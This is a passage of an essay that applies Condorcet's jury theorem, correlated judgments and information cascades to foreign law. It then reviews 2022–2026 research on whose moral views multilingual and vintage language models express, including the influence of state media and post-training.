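*Roper* meets the conditions only in part. A country's law may not match its people's beliefs. For example, most British people wanted hanging back for decades after Parliament suspended it in 1965. The foreign laws also weren't independent of one another. By 2005 every country except the United States and Somalia had ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which forbids executing people for crimes committed under 18, and the more than 190 ratifications of this one text can't be counted as separate verdicts. Posner and Sunstein concluded that their conditions gave qualified support to American states consulting one another, but raised questions about the Supreme Court's use of foreign law.

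### The jury theorem

Posner and Sunstein based their argument on a result that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. Imagine a yes-or-no question with a correct answer and an odd number of judges, n. Each judge is right with probability p, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

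Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. With three judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 percent of the time, slightly more often than any single judge.

| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
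|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

As judges join, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below it. Anyone who relies on a majority therefore has to know which side of one half the judges fall on, and the vote doesn't show this. If 61 of 101 judges condemn a practice, they may be usually right and looking at a real wrong, or usually mistaken and looking at something harmless.

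*Courts of Many Minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2011) shows that the size of a majority does not establish that it is right, either. If every voter in a large population is right 51 percent of the time and votes independently, the majority is very probably right but wins by only about 51 to 49. But if most voters follow one mistaken leader, the wrong side wins by a landslide. Near-unanimous approval of slavery in 1700 is therefore no better evidence than a narrow majority would have been, unless those who approved had judged independently.

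The theorem also assumes that the judges are equally good. Three independent judges who are each right 80 percent of the time produce a correct majority about 90 percent of the time. Adding two who guess lowers the figure to 82 percent. This supports Scalia's complaint that the *Roper* majority had counted tyrannies with courts they controlled alongside everyone else. But someone who counts only respectable countries may exclude those that have recognised the error. The United States did not recognise Haiti until 1862, so an American who consulted only recognised governments in 1850 would have left out the country that knew most about slavery.

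### Correlated judgments

Independence is the assumption that real societies are most likely to break. Statisticians measure the failure with a correlation, r. At r = 0, learning that one judge is right tells you nothing about the others, and at r = 1 the judges are all right or all wrong together. When n judges have an average correlation of r, they are worth roughly this many independent ones:

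effective number ≈ n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

So 100 judges with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 5 independent judges (100/20.8). Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 5. A majority of five independent judges who are each right 60 percent of the time is correct about 68 percent of the time.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to fall from its expected value. For n independent judges, the variance of the share who are right is p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, and the effective number is the size of an independent group whose share would have the same variance.

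The formula is only an approximation, and it can be badly wrong, because equal variance does not guarantee equal reliability. Take 101 judges who are each right 60 percent of the time overall, with an average correlation of 0.2 between their judgments. Suppose that they all copy a single judge on a fifth of the questions and judge independently on the rest. Their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. Suppose instead that half of the questions are easy, and each judge is right on 82 percent of them, while the other half are deceptive, and each judge is right on only 38 percent. The majority then gets almost every easy question right and almost every deceptive one wrong, so it is right about half the time, less often than a single judge. The average correlation is the same in both cases, so anyone assessing a majority also needs to know what produced the correlation.

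*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) examines those causes. A common cause can link the opinions of judges who never influence one another, though people often assume such judges are independent. In one of the paper's examples, sunny weather makes every member of a jury see more good in the defendant, so their votes can move together even if they never speak to each other. The usefulness of captives may have been a common cause of approval for slavery. If it persuaded peoples on both sides of the Atlantic that slavery was acceptable, their separate approvals were weaker evidence than they looked.

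Shared evidence is also a common cause. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), point out that jurors usually respond to one body of evidence about a crime rather than to the crime itself. If that evidence is misleading, extra jurors will be misled too. South Africa's lawyers made this complaint at the International Court about UN delegates who had all listened to the same few exiles.

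Suppose, then, that some shared cause misleads every judge with probability c. Whenever it does, the majority is wrong, so adding judges cannot raise the majority's reliability above 1 − c. If c is 0.1 and each judge is otherwise right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 101 judges is right about 88 percent of the time, and a majority of a million would be right only 90 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a more general limit for cases where a common cause may leave judges better than chance, worse than chance or exactly at chance. As the group grows, the majority's reliability approaches the probability that the judges are better than chance, plus half the probability that they are exactly at chance.

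Counting only judges who faced the same circumstances may not avoid this limit, even if their remaining differences are independent, because some circumstances make most people wrong. In 1700, for example, authors lived in a world where slavery was profitable and slaves did not publish. These authors might have reasoned quite separately while each was still more likely to approve of slavery than to condemn it. They would then resemble the judges in the table's right-hand column, and consulting more of them would make the majority less reliable.

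Spiekermann and Goodin think judges can plausibly do worse than chance only if something influences them all. A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so if most judges are wrong, something must be pushing them in the same direction. This suggests looking for a shared blind spot by searching for that influence rather than counting the opinions again.

### Courts that copy, and Galton's problem

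Judges can also lose their independence by doing what Posner and Sunstein recommend. Spiekermann and Goodin study courts that defer to earlier courts, and note that their analysis also applies, with minor changes, to deference to foreign courts. They use an economic model called an information cascade, in which courts decide the same question in turn and each sees the earlier rulings but not the private opinions behind them.

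Suppose each court's private opinion is right 60 percent of the time, and a court follows its own opinion when the evidence is evenly balanced. A cascade begins if the first two courts rule the same way. Their two opinions outweigh the third court's own, so it follows them whatever it privately thinks, and so does every court after it. The first two courts are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16, and if they split, the next pair starts over. The cascade therefore settles on the right answer 0.36/0.52 of the time, or about 69 percent. A hundred courts might agree on the basis of only two opinions. If 101 courts had each voted before seeing the others' rulings, their majority would have been right 98 percent of the time.

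The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule calls this the "Burkean Paradox", after Edmund Burke, who urged respect for inherited wisdom. If every generation defers to the last, there is little wisdom to inherit. It therefore helps if courts give some extra weight to their own opinions. If each court in the example gave its own opinion as much weight as three others, the courts would keep following their own opinions until one side led by four, and the eventual consensus would be right about 84 percent of the time. Spiekermann and Goodin cite psychological research by Ward Edwards, who found that people revise their opinions less than new evidence warrants, so real courts may copy each other less than the courts in the model do.

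Anthropologists had faced the problem of copying long before. In 1888 Edward Tylor told the Anthropological Institute in London that, among about 350 peoples, certain customs of marriage and descent occurred together more often than chance would explain. Francis Galton asked how many of these cases were independent, since peoples might have borrowed their customs from neighbours or inherited them from common ancestors. Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem. Murdock and White's small sample was one response to it. Other researchers include neighbouring societies and estimate how much of the resemblance is associated with geographic distance or shared language family.

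Tanaka's survey of equality clauses has Galton's problem too. Around 1960 British officials gave many colonies bills of rights modelled on Nigeria's, which was modelled on the European Convention on Human Rights. A language model's corpus can contain many such copies, with far more from some societies than from others. A copy is still some evidence if the government was free to reject the foreign rule and examined the reasons for it before adopting it, because the government then added some judgment of its own.

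This is in tension with Richardson's reply to Golemboski. Contact with outsiders may improve a person's conscience, but if the person then agrees with them, the agreement is no longer independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same trade-off in group discussion, which spreads information and usually makes each member more competent, but also makes their views more alike. In its most extreme illustration, discussion raises each member's accuracy from 40 to 80 percent. Eleven independent judges at 40 percent have a correct majority only a quarter of the time. If discussion raised each to 80 percent, the group would be right 80 percent of the time even if its members agreed on everything. When most people share an error, then, exposing them to a good foreign argument helps more than keeping their opinions separate. Where possible, though, someone should record what each side thought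 before they met.

### Rosenkranz's objection

Rosenkranz objects that the theorem works only if all the judges answer the same question. Condorcet imagined people everywhere looking for the correct answers to universal questions of law and policy. The framers of the American Constitution preferred to divide decisions among states, juries and two houses of Congress, which have different perspectives and answer slightly different questions. They gave foreign governments no part in these decisions. He concludes that the Constitution itself rules out using foreign law to interpret it as a general practice.

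Posner and Sunstein (2007) reply in *On Learning from Others* that what matters is whether Condorcet's theorem gives courts a reason to treat foreign decisions as relevant information, not whether Condorcet influenced the framers. They had asked when any court or legislature should learn from others, and they say that defending the Supreme Court "was not our goal". They also accept that a judge who wants only the original meaning of a text from 1791 has little use for the current practice of other countries.

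The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rosenkranz may well be right about how to read the Constitution, since Iran's parliament has never tried to interpret the Eighth Amendment. But whether it is cruel to execute someone for a crime committed at 17 is a separate question, which people in Iran and Missouri can both consider. A German court might also explain why it is cruel, and an American judge could weigh that explanation without giving Germany a say in the ruling.

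His requirement of a common question is also useful outside constitutional law, because identical laws can answer different questions. Some Virginia planters supported the 1808 American ban on importing slaves partly because it would raise the value of the people they already held, so it would be a mistake to count their support as a judgment that the trade was wrong. Similarly, Britain voted against sanctions on South Africa without believing that apartheid was just.

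### Whether moral questions have correct answers

The theorem applies only to questions that judges can get right or wrong. If slavery is wrong only by the standards of certain societies, adding up British and Carolinian opinions of it would be like polling several countries on which side of the road to drive. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that their framework excludes any theory in which people's opinions determine the correct answer.

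According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the theorem can apply even if people construct morality rather than discover it, provided they do so before the vote. For example, once a society has settled that cruelty is wrong, the question of whether flogging is cruel may have a correct answer, even if most people get it wrong. On this view, outsiders can point out, as the Germantown settlers did, that a society is breaking its own standards, but they cannot show that the standards themselves are mistaken.

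Even if moral questions have correct answers, there is no easy way to find out whether p is above one half. A hospital can compare its doctors' diagnoses with later autopsies, but moral judgments have no comparable check. The nearest substitute is to compare past societies' judgments with those of later people, and by that test most societies were badly wrong about slavery for thousands of years. But the test assumes that the later judges are right. Many people now condemn slavery, but they learned to do so from much the same schoolbooks, so by the formula above they may count as only a few independent judges.

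The theorem applies better to the factual claims in moral disputes. Defenders of slavery predicted that emancipation would lead to massacre, and emancipation in the British Caribbean tested that prediction in the 1830s. *Roper* depended partly on how well adolescents control their impulses, which psychologists in any country can measure. Several independent findings on points like these are stronger evidence than one, in the way Condorcet described. But a person could accept all of them and still deny that the interests of slaves or young murderers matter very much.

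Agreement among societies is good evidence only if they were not all under the same pressure to answer wrongly. For slavery, the most obvious pressure was profit, which is less likely to explain a judgment that goes against the judge's own interest. The Sheffield cutlers who petitioned against the slave trade are therefore better witnesses than an equal number of planters, though even they could have been mistaken.

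## 2022 to 2026: whose moral views multilingual models express

People who build a training corpus collect the pages they can reach and don't select writers by what they had to lose. A society that publishes a lot online therefore supplies a lot of the text. Since 2022, researchers have looked for foreign opinions in the text and studied how those opinions affect models' outputs.

### How much text each society supplies

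Many developers start with a free archive of web pages from the non-profit Common Crawl. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to suggest sites. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of two collections drawn from this archive. FineWeb has over 15 trillion tokens of English, where a token is a word or part of a word. FineWeb-2 covers the other languages and has over 3 trillion words. The different units prevent an exact comparison, but the English collection is larger, because English usually needs fewer than two tokens per word.

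English was the language of 49.5 percent of websites in mid-August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0 percent and German at 5.9 percent, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). A website can have one page or a million, so these figures are only a rough guide to the amount of text in each language. Language is also an imperfect guide to which society produced a text, because English text comes from Nigeria and India as well as the United States.

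To see what unequal shares do, suppose that ten societies have formed their opinions independently. One of them supplies 80 percent of the text, and the other nine share the remaining 20 percent equally. If influence follows volume, the model's verdict is a weighted average of the ten opinions, and it is as variable as an equal average of this many:

effective number of societies = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

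The large society adds 0.8², or 0.64, to the sum. Each of the nine small societies has a share of about 0.022, and the squares of their shares add up to 0.004. The effective number is therefore 1/0.644, or about 1.6. If the developer cut the large society's share to 40 percent and divided the rest equally among the other nine, the effective number would rise to 5. With ten equal shares, it would be 10.

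The ten societies here are independent and differ only in how much text they supply, so this loss is separate from the one caused by correlated judgments, and a real corpus has both.

A larger share of the training text may not mean more influence on the model, however. Developers can repeat scarce text during training or leave out some of the English. A model might also rely mainly on Chinese text when asked a question in Chinese, and then the mix of texts within each language would matter more than the mix in the whole corpus.

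### Early tests

The first results conflicted. According to *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023), Hämmerl and colleagues (2022) found that multilingual models captured moral norms in a handful of cultures with different languages. But Arora and colleagues (2022) tested 13 languages and found no correlation between the models' answers and the values of the countries where people speak those languages.

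Ramezani and Xu themselves studied models that had learned almost entirely from English. Only about 7 percent of the training text for GPT-3, the largest of them, was in other languages. They gave each model pairs of sentences such as "In Egypt getting a divorce is right" and "In Egypt getting a divorce is wrong", and compared the probabilities of the final words:

moral score = log (probability of approving word / probability of disapproving word), averaged over five pairs

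If a model gives "right" twice the probability of "wrong", the score for that pair is about 0.69. A positive score means approval.

The World Values Survey asked people in 55 countries about 19 moral topics, and GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the countries' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the prompt named no country, GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings of a separate group of English speakers. That group had rated easier matters, such as whether one should kill people, so part of the gap isn't due to culture. But the models also described rich Western countries more accurately than other countries on the survey's own topics.

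GPT-3 made systematic errors about poorer and non-Western countries, scoring political violence and a man beating his wife as more acceptable there than the people who lived there said they were. A model that learns about a country from English text relies largely on what outsiders wrote, and outsiders write more about a distant country's violence than about its people's ordinary disapproval of violence. Even a large number of texts about a society therefore can't replace texts written by its members.

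These tests mostly measured how well models described each country's views, not whose verdict they gave when nobody named a country.

### One model in six languages

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models judge moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and explain their reasoning in the language of the question. Their paper, *One Model, Many Morals*, first appeared in September 2025, and its revised version covers 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

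One set of dilemmas, UniMoral, includes judgments from native speakers of each language. A model that drew on Hindi speakers' judgment when asked in Hindi should agree with them about as well as it agrees with English speakers in English, but the models fell far short of this.

| Language | Match with native speakers' judgments (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
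| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

A low score in Hindi could mean that the model was applying American values, but it could also mean that the model understood Hindi less well, or that the Hindi speakers agreed less with one another, which would make any model's task harder. Still, the scores are evidence against the idea that asking a model in a language is enough to get its speakers' opinion. The models matched Chinese annotators' judgments of dilemmas best when they answered in Russian, with a score of 0.51, and English, Chinese and Spanish were close behind. These small differences probably have little to do with culture, since there is no obvious reason why Russian speakers' morality would be the best guide to Chinese opinion.

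Farid and colleagues then examined the explanations given by one model, Qwen-3.5-27B. In five of the six languages, these were mainly about consequences. The Hindi explanations were more about duty, which fits some accounts of South Asian moral thinking. This is the best sign of a local outlook in the explanations, but another model labelled them, and a single expert checked only 40 of the labels. The researchers also had questionnaires on the moral values of the people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of those values predicted the models' choices.

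Finally, they searched the public training data of the model OLMo-2 for phrases that also appeared in its answers. About 97 percent of the matching web sources for English answers were in English, and 89 percent of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese. Only about 3 percent of the words in the English answers were exact copies of a source. Shared phrases cannot show what caused a verdict, but together with the other results they suggest that OLMo-2 took its wording from texts in each language without adopting the values of that language's speakers.

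Durmus and colleagues had found something similar in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They asked a model from the AI company Anthropic questions from international surveys. Its default answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question into another language did not necessarily make the model's answers closest to the opinions of that language's speakers.

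### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a model's verdicts on a story in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she first takes a paternity test. The model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese. Either reading the story in Chinese gave the model a different impression of the facts, or writing out its reasoning in Chinese led it to a different verdict.

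To separate the effect of the story's language from that of the reasoning language, the researchers told nine models which language to reason in. The models judged 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 from a Chinese collection, in all four combinations of story and reasoning language. The table gives the average change in the share of verdicts that blamed the person telling the story.

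| What the researchers changed | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the story | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Language of the reasoning | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |

The language of the reasoning mattered about twice as much. Many individual changes cancelled out in these averages. In the set of dilemmas where it was less stable, each model changed between 16 and 37 percent of its verdicts across conditions.

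Most models became more lenient in Chinese, which generally took them further from the Chinese annotators. The annotators blamed the narrator in half of the Chinese dilemmas, and all 13 models that took the basic test already blamed the narrator less often than that. If the models had been drawing on Chinese opinion, they should have moved closer to the annotators.

The models also kept much the same moral priorities. Li, Kang and De Bie estimated how well considerations such as care, loyalty and authority predicted each model's verdicts, then ranked these considerations by importance. The rankings in different conditions had an average correlation of 0.88. In their discussion, they say that models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese, but in their conclusion they write that the reasoning language activates "genuinely different moral frameworks". The stable rankings fit the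 first description better. Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long, so some of the leniency may be due to models considering each case less fully.

Lu, Song and Zhang reported a more clearly cultural difference in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE standard psychological tests in English and Chinese. In Chinese, both models put more weight on people's ties to one another and paid more attention to context, as Chinese participants tend to do. This is better evidence that text from a society can affect a model's default answers, but the tests measured habits of thought, not whether the model would judge a practice wrong. Telling GPT to answer as a Chinese person produced much the same shift, which suggests that some of it is imitation.

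None of these experiments shows a model using one society's judgment to correct another's. At most, they show that a model asked in Chinese expresses views more common in China, in which case a person in Shanghai using Chinese would get more of the local view instead of an outside one.

### What a government can teach a model

A model that relies on local text will also learn from whoever controls that text. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department writes some news articles and has newspapers print them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected 530,694 such articles and added 198,872 from an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They looked for long passages from these articles in about 189 million Chinese documents from CulturaX, a public collection of training text.

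About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which was 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread beyond its source. A developer who blocked those sites would have removed only about 0.2 percent of the Chinese documents and left the other copies. In a different collection, Li, Haider and colleagues also put Chinese state media at 0.2 percent, because they counted only pages on the outlets' own websites.

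To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model that had seen little Chinese. They trained separate copies on government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages, then gave each copy standard post-training in English. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect. The researchers also asked copies trained on 64,000 documents whether China is an autocracy. The copy trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, as the original model had, but the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

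This experiment is good evidence of cause, because the copies differed only in the text they had received. It probably exaggerates the size of the effect in commercial models, which learn from far more Chinese text of other kinds. But commercial models show the same pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which was which. They picked the Chinese answer as more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions not about China, they picked it about half the time. When another model judged the answers, the gap was wider for the larger models. Claude Opus was more favourable in Chinese on 88.2 percent of questions, and the smaller Claude Sonnet on 68.8 percent.

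Waight and colleagues extended the test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more prompts in its own language drew answers favourable to its government, compared with prompts in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports that the researchers found the same pattern in 38 countries with GPT-5.5, a much newer model. Countries differ in many ways besides press freedom, so this comparison proves little alone, but it is more convincing alongside the Llama experiment.

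State media can account for a much larger share of web pages in smaller languages. Li, Haider and colleagues traced 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 to state media, along with 8.3 percent of the Turkmen and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian. Their definition includes independent public broadcasters, which supplied all the state media pages in Māori and Norwegian Nynorsk. It also includes foreign governments' outlets, such as the American-funded Radio Free Asia, so the Uyghur figure does not show how much text came from the Chinese government. Still, in a language with so few pages, a few outlets can supply a large part of the political text a model is trained on.

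Censorship has the same effect by removing critics' writing, but it is harder to measure because nobody can count pages that were never published. Publishers can also remove text themselves. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of the state media pages in FineWeb's English crawls in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025, with independent public broadcasters supplying the rest. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise to independent publishers who had begun to block the programs that copy web pages. Part of the increase depends on how they classified outlets, but with an older classification the share still rose from 33 to 82 percent. State media made up only 0.19 percent of the English pages in 2025, so the change matters less for English than it would for a language with little other text.

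### Whether answers in other languages correct the slant

A person who asks a model about China's government in both Chinese and English can compare the answers and notice the difference, which a reader with only a Chinese newspaper cannot do. But the model does not make this comparison unprompted. It was trained on the English criticism that shaped its English answers along with the Chinese text, and that criticism did not close the gap in Chinese.

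Chinese text can also influence a model's answers in other languages. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news, its answers about China became more favourable in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, in Korean. These languages share some written characters with Chinese, and the effect was strongest where they shared the most. The training also affected English answers. So agreement between a model's Chinese and Japanese answers may reflect a single Chinese source, just as Wesley's tract against slavery repeated Benezet's.

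English is not a neutral standard either. A difference between the Chinese and English answers shows that at least one of them is wrong or incomplete, but not which one. Governments also publish in English to reach foreigners. Li, Haider and colleagues compared Russian state-controlled outlets, which had 215,984 English articles, with Ukrainian ones, which had 4,066. One Russian article said that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, and a Ukrainian one said that Russia had annexed it. Training data that included both sets would contain about fifty times as many articles from the Russian side, for reasons unrelated to who was right. Most English news about Crimea, though, comes from neither government.

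Li, Haider and colleagues tested the effect of combining rival accounts on four models that looked up articles before answering questions about 251 disputed territories. In one condition, a model that received a question in Russian could consult only Russian state media. In another, it could consult the state media of every country that claimed the territory. With the combined articles, every model answered more consistently across languages, but the answers matched Wikipedia, the researchers' standard of accuracy, least often.

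The models became more consistent without becoming more accurate. This is a useful warning, even though Wikipedia can be wrong about a border and looking up an article is different from learning from it in training. Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to expect greater accuracy when the sources are governments arguing for their own claims.

### How post-training strengthens or mutes outside views

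Post-training does not always erase what a model learned from one country's newspapers. In the Llama experiment, standard post-training in English left the pro-government slant in the Chinese answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations*, which compared models before and after post-training, similarly found that their internal moral categories came from the first stage of training and that post-training "selectively rewired" them.

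The effect of training a model on human ratings can depend on who gives the ratings. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with American opinion surveys. Models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of Americans with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of OpenAI's models that were also trained on human ratings were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and richer Americans. One of these models gave answers approving of President Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, although Americans were divided about him. The models differed in other ways too, so the ratings may not explain the whole shift, but the result resembles the Charleston example.

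The programs that score answers can also favour some countries. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), Ryan, Held and Yang gave one such program a conversation in which a user asks where the assistant comes from, and changed only the country in the reply. The program scored replies naming English-speaking Western countries higher than replies naming countries in the Middle East and Africa. There is no good reason to score one of these replies above another. This preference need not carry over to moral questions, but it shows that a scoring program can learn a ranking of countries that nobody intended.

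Further training can also strengthen outside views. When Ramezani and Xu trained their English models on survey answers from many countries, the models described those countries' norms more accurately but English speakers' norms less accurately. Better descriptions need not change a model's default answers, as in Dierking and her colleagues' experiment.

A developer who wanted the same moral answers in every language could easily hide outside views by accident. Waight and colleagues note that a company could remove the differences between languages by secretly translating every question, or by extensive further training. If it translated every question into English, someone asking in Chinese would no longer get the Publicity Department's account of Chinese politics. But someone asking in Hindi about a family dispute would get the verdict that the English text and the raters had produced,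 and might never learn that most Hindi speakers disagreed.

### Which premises the results support

The premise that other societies' texts are in the corpus is largely true of societies that publish a great deal online, but much weaker for smaller languages and for dissidents whose government can remove what they write. The Llama experiment supports the premise that training gives those texts weight in the model's verdicts, since a few thousand articles changed its answers. But the changes were mostly in answers in Chinese and closely related scripts. The argument depends on foreign texts influencing the answers people get in their own language, and there is little evidence that they do.

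The experiments do not test whether societies err on different moral questions. Family disputes on Reddit and claims to Crimea are poor material for such a test because they have no agreed answers to check a model against. The question of slavery does have an agreed answer, but a fair test would need a model trained without the writings of people who judged slavery in later times.

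## 2024 to 2026: models trained only on old texts

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text published before a chosen date. If the texts are dated correctly, its training data contains no later moral judgments. If a model with an 1850 cutoff condemned slavery, it could only have learned to do so from people who wrote while slavery was still lawful in South Carolina, and researchers could then try to identify those people.

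The idea of asking such models about moral attitudes is recent. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) credits the psychologist Michael Varnum and his colleagues with suggesting in 2024 that models of historical text might approximate the responses of people who can no longer be surveyed. A modern model told to forget what it knows about later periods often uses that knowledge anyway, especially when it bears only indirectly on the question.

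### Building TypewriterLM

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its training corpus is 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, mostly from the nineteenth century. Nearly 98 percent came from books that Harvard's library had digitised. The rest included British Library books, parliamentary debates, scientific papers and trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

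Digitized old books contain modern text, such as library stamps, web addresses added by scanning services, and editors' credits. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to delete all of these. They also built the model's list of word pieces from the old texts, because a modern model's list would have contained modern words.

Post-training is harder to keep free of modern influence, because developers usually rely on people or modern models to write the sample answers. Luo and colleagues allowed an answer only if its words came from a single passage in an old source, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected every answer that broke the rule. For one set of 1,000 examples, the modern model Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the answers, and people checked the questions for later knowledge. Modern taste could still have influenced the choice of answers, because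 a language model ranked the candidates and may have favoured those that a reader today would find agreeable.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage is text or views from after the cutoff that enter a vintage model by mistake. Luo and colleagues looked for it with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. One test measures how improbable the model finds a sentence about each event:

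bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the sentence) / length of the sentence in bytes

A byte is about one letter, and a higher score means the model gave the sentence a lower probability. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events up to its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. The scores of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed fairly level across decades.

In the other test, the researchers asked the model to explain and date 1,744 of the events, and another modern model marked the answers. One version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2 percent of the events before its cutoff and 0.1 percent of those after it. When a correct detail alone was enough, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 percent. The low leakage is partly due to the model's poor recall, since a model that can give a correct detail for only a fifth of the events before its cutoff would probably also fail to reveal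 most of what had leaked.

Even a rare leak of later text can matter a great deal for a moral question. When Luo and colleagues asked an earlier version of TypewriterLM about the Civil Rights Act, it replied that the act had abolished segregation in 1964 and expanded freedom of choice. The current version does not give quite the same answer. They traced the earlier answer to a likely source, the printed journal of the US House of Representatives. The filter had dated every volume to 1789, when the series began, so volumes from the late twentieth century passed as old books. With an 1850 cutoff, the same mistake would let in the journal for January 1865, when the House voted to abolish slavery.

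Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may also have leaked in, and that these are hard to detect because someone has to elicit specific answers and judge them. A date such as 1964 reveals a leaked fact, but an antislavery sentence from 1880 may look much like one from 1840.

### Talkie and its modern raters

Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released a larger vintage model, Talkie, in 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court decisions as well as books. It is much more accurate about its period than TypewriterLM. In the test of 1,744 events, it explained and dated 34.5 percent of those before its cutoff and almost none of the later ones. But it could name the American president of 1936, and in one run it described the start of the New Deal in 1933.

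Talkie's builders used modern models in post-training. According to Luo and colleagues, they relied on AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters. This exposes Talkie to later judgments that its corpus had excluded. Like the Charleston model's answer, any condemnation of slavery in Talkie's output might reflect its raters more than its corpus. A moral test should therefore use a vintage model with no post-training, or with post-training at least as strict as TypewriterLM's.

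### Twelve moral questions

Yakura and colleagues compared moral verdicts from Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They started with about 420 survey questions, mainly from old Gallup polls. They added 44 from the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972. For each subject, they picked the question on which opinion had changed most. Then they dropped questions about facts and questions that a reader in 1930 would not have understood, which left 41. They rewrote twelve of these as unfinished sentences with no moral words.

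The twelve sentences cover the following practices:

- **Sex and family:** contraception, abortion, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, marriage between people of different races, and hitting a child who misbehaves.
- **Work and office:** paid jobs for married women, women in high political office, and the employment of an openly gay teacher.
- **Life, death and weapons:** the death penalty, euthanasia, and police permits for guns.

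Small changes in wording mattered. Talkie interpreted a sentence about a woman who "ends a pregnancy" as describing childbirth until the researchers added the word "deliberately".

Each model completed every sentence 25 times with random sampling and once with the most likely words, and the researchers generally counted the most frequent side as its answer. The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve sentences. In Talkie's completions, for example, the death penalty for murder was justifiable, and marriages between people of different races were unsuccessful because such differences were "hostile to harmony in marriage".

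The models disagreed on ten of the twelve sentences, but this can't show how often the moral views of 1930 and 2026 conflict in general. Yakura and colleagues describe the sentences as a sample of contested positions, and they picked some of them because opinion had changed. In trsials, 94 of GPT-5.5's 300 answers contained commentary on the question instead of a verdict, so the researchers made it choose between two verdicts. The models also differ in size and training, so the cutoff may not explain every disagreement. Talkie's builders also released a model of the same design trained on modern web pages, which would allow a fairer comparison.

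Eight of the sentences came from Gallup questions, and Talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. This is weak confirmation, since random guessing would match at least five of eight polls 36 percent of the time. The polls are also a poor standard for 1930, because Gallup began in 1935 and first asked some of these questions in the 1960s. Talkie matched five of seven polls if abortion is excluded because the 1962 poll asked about a particular case.

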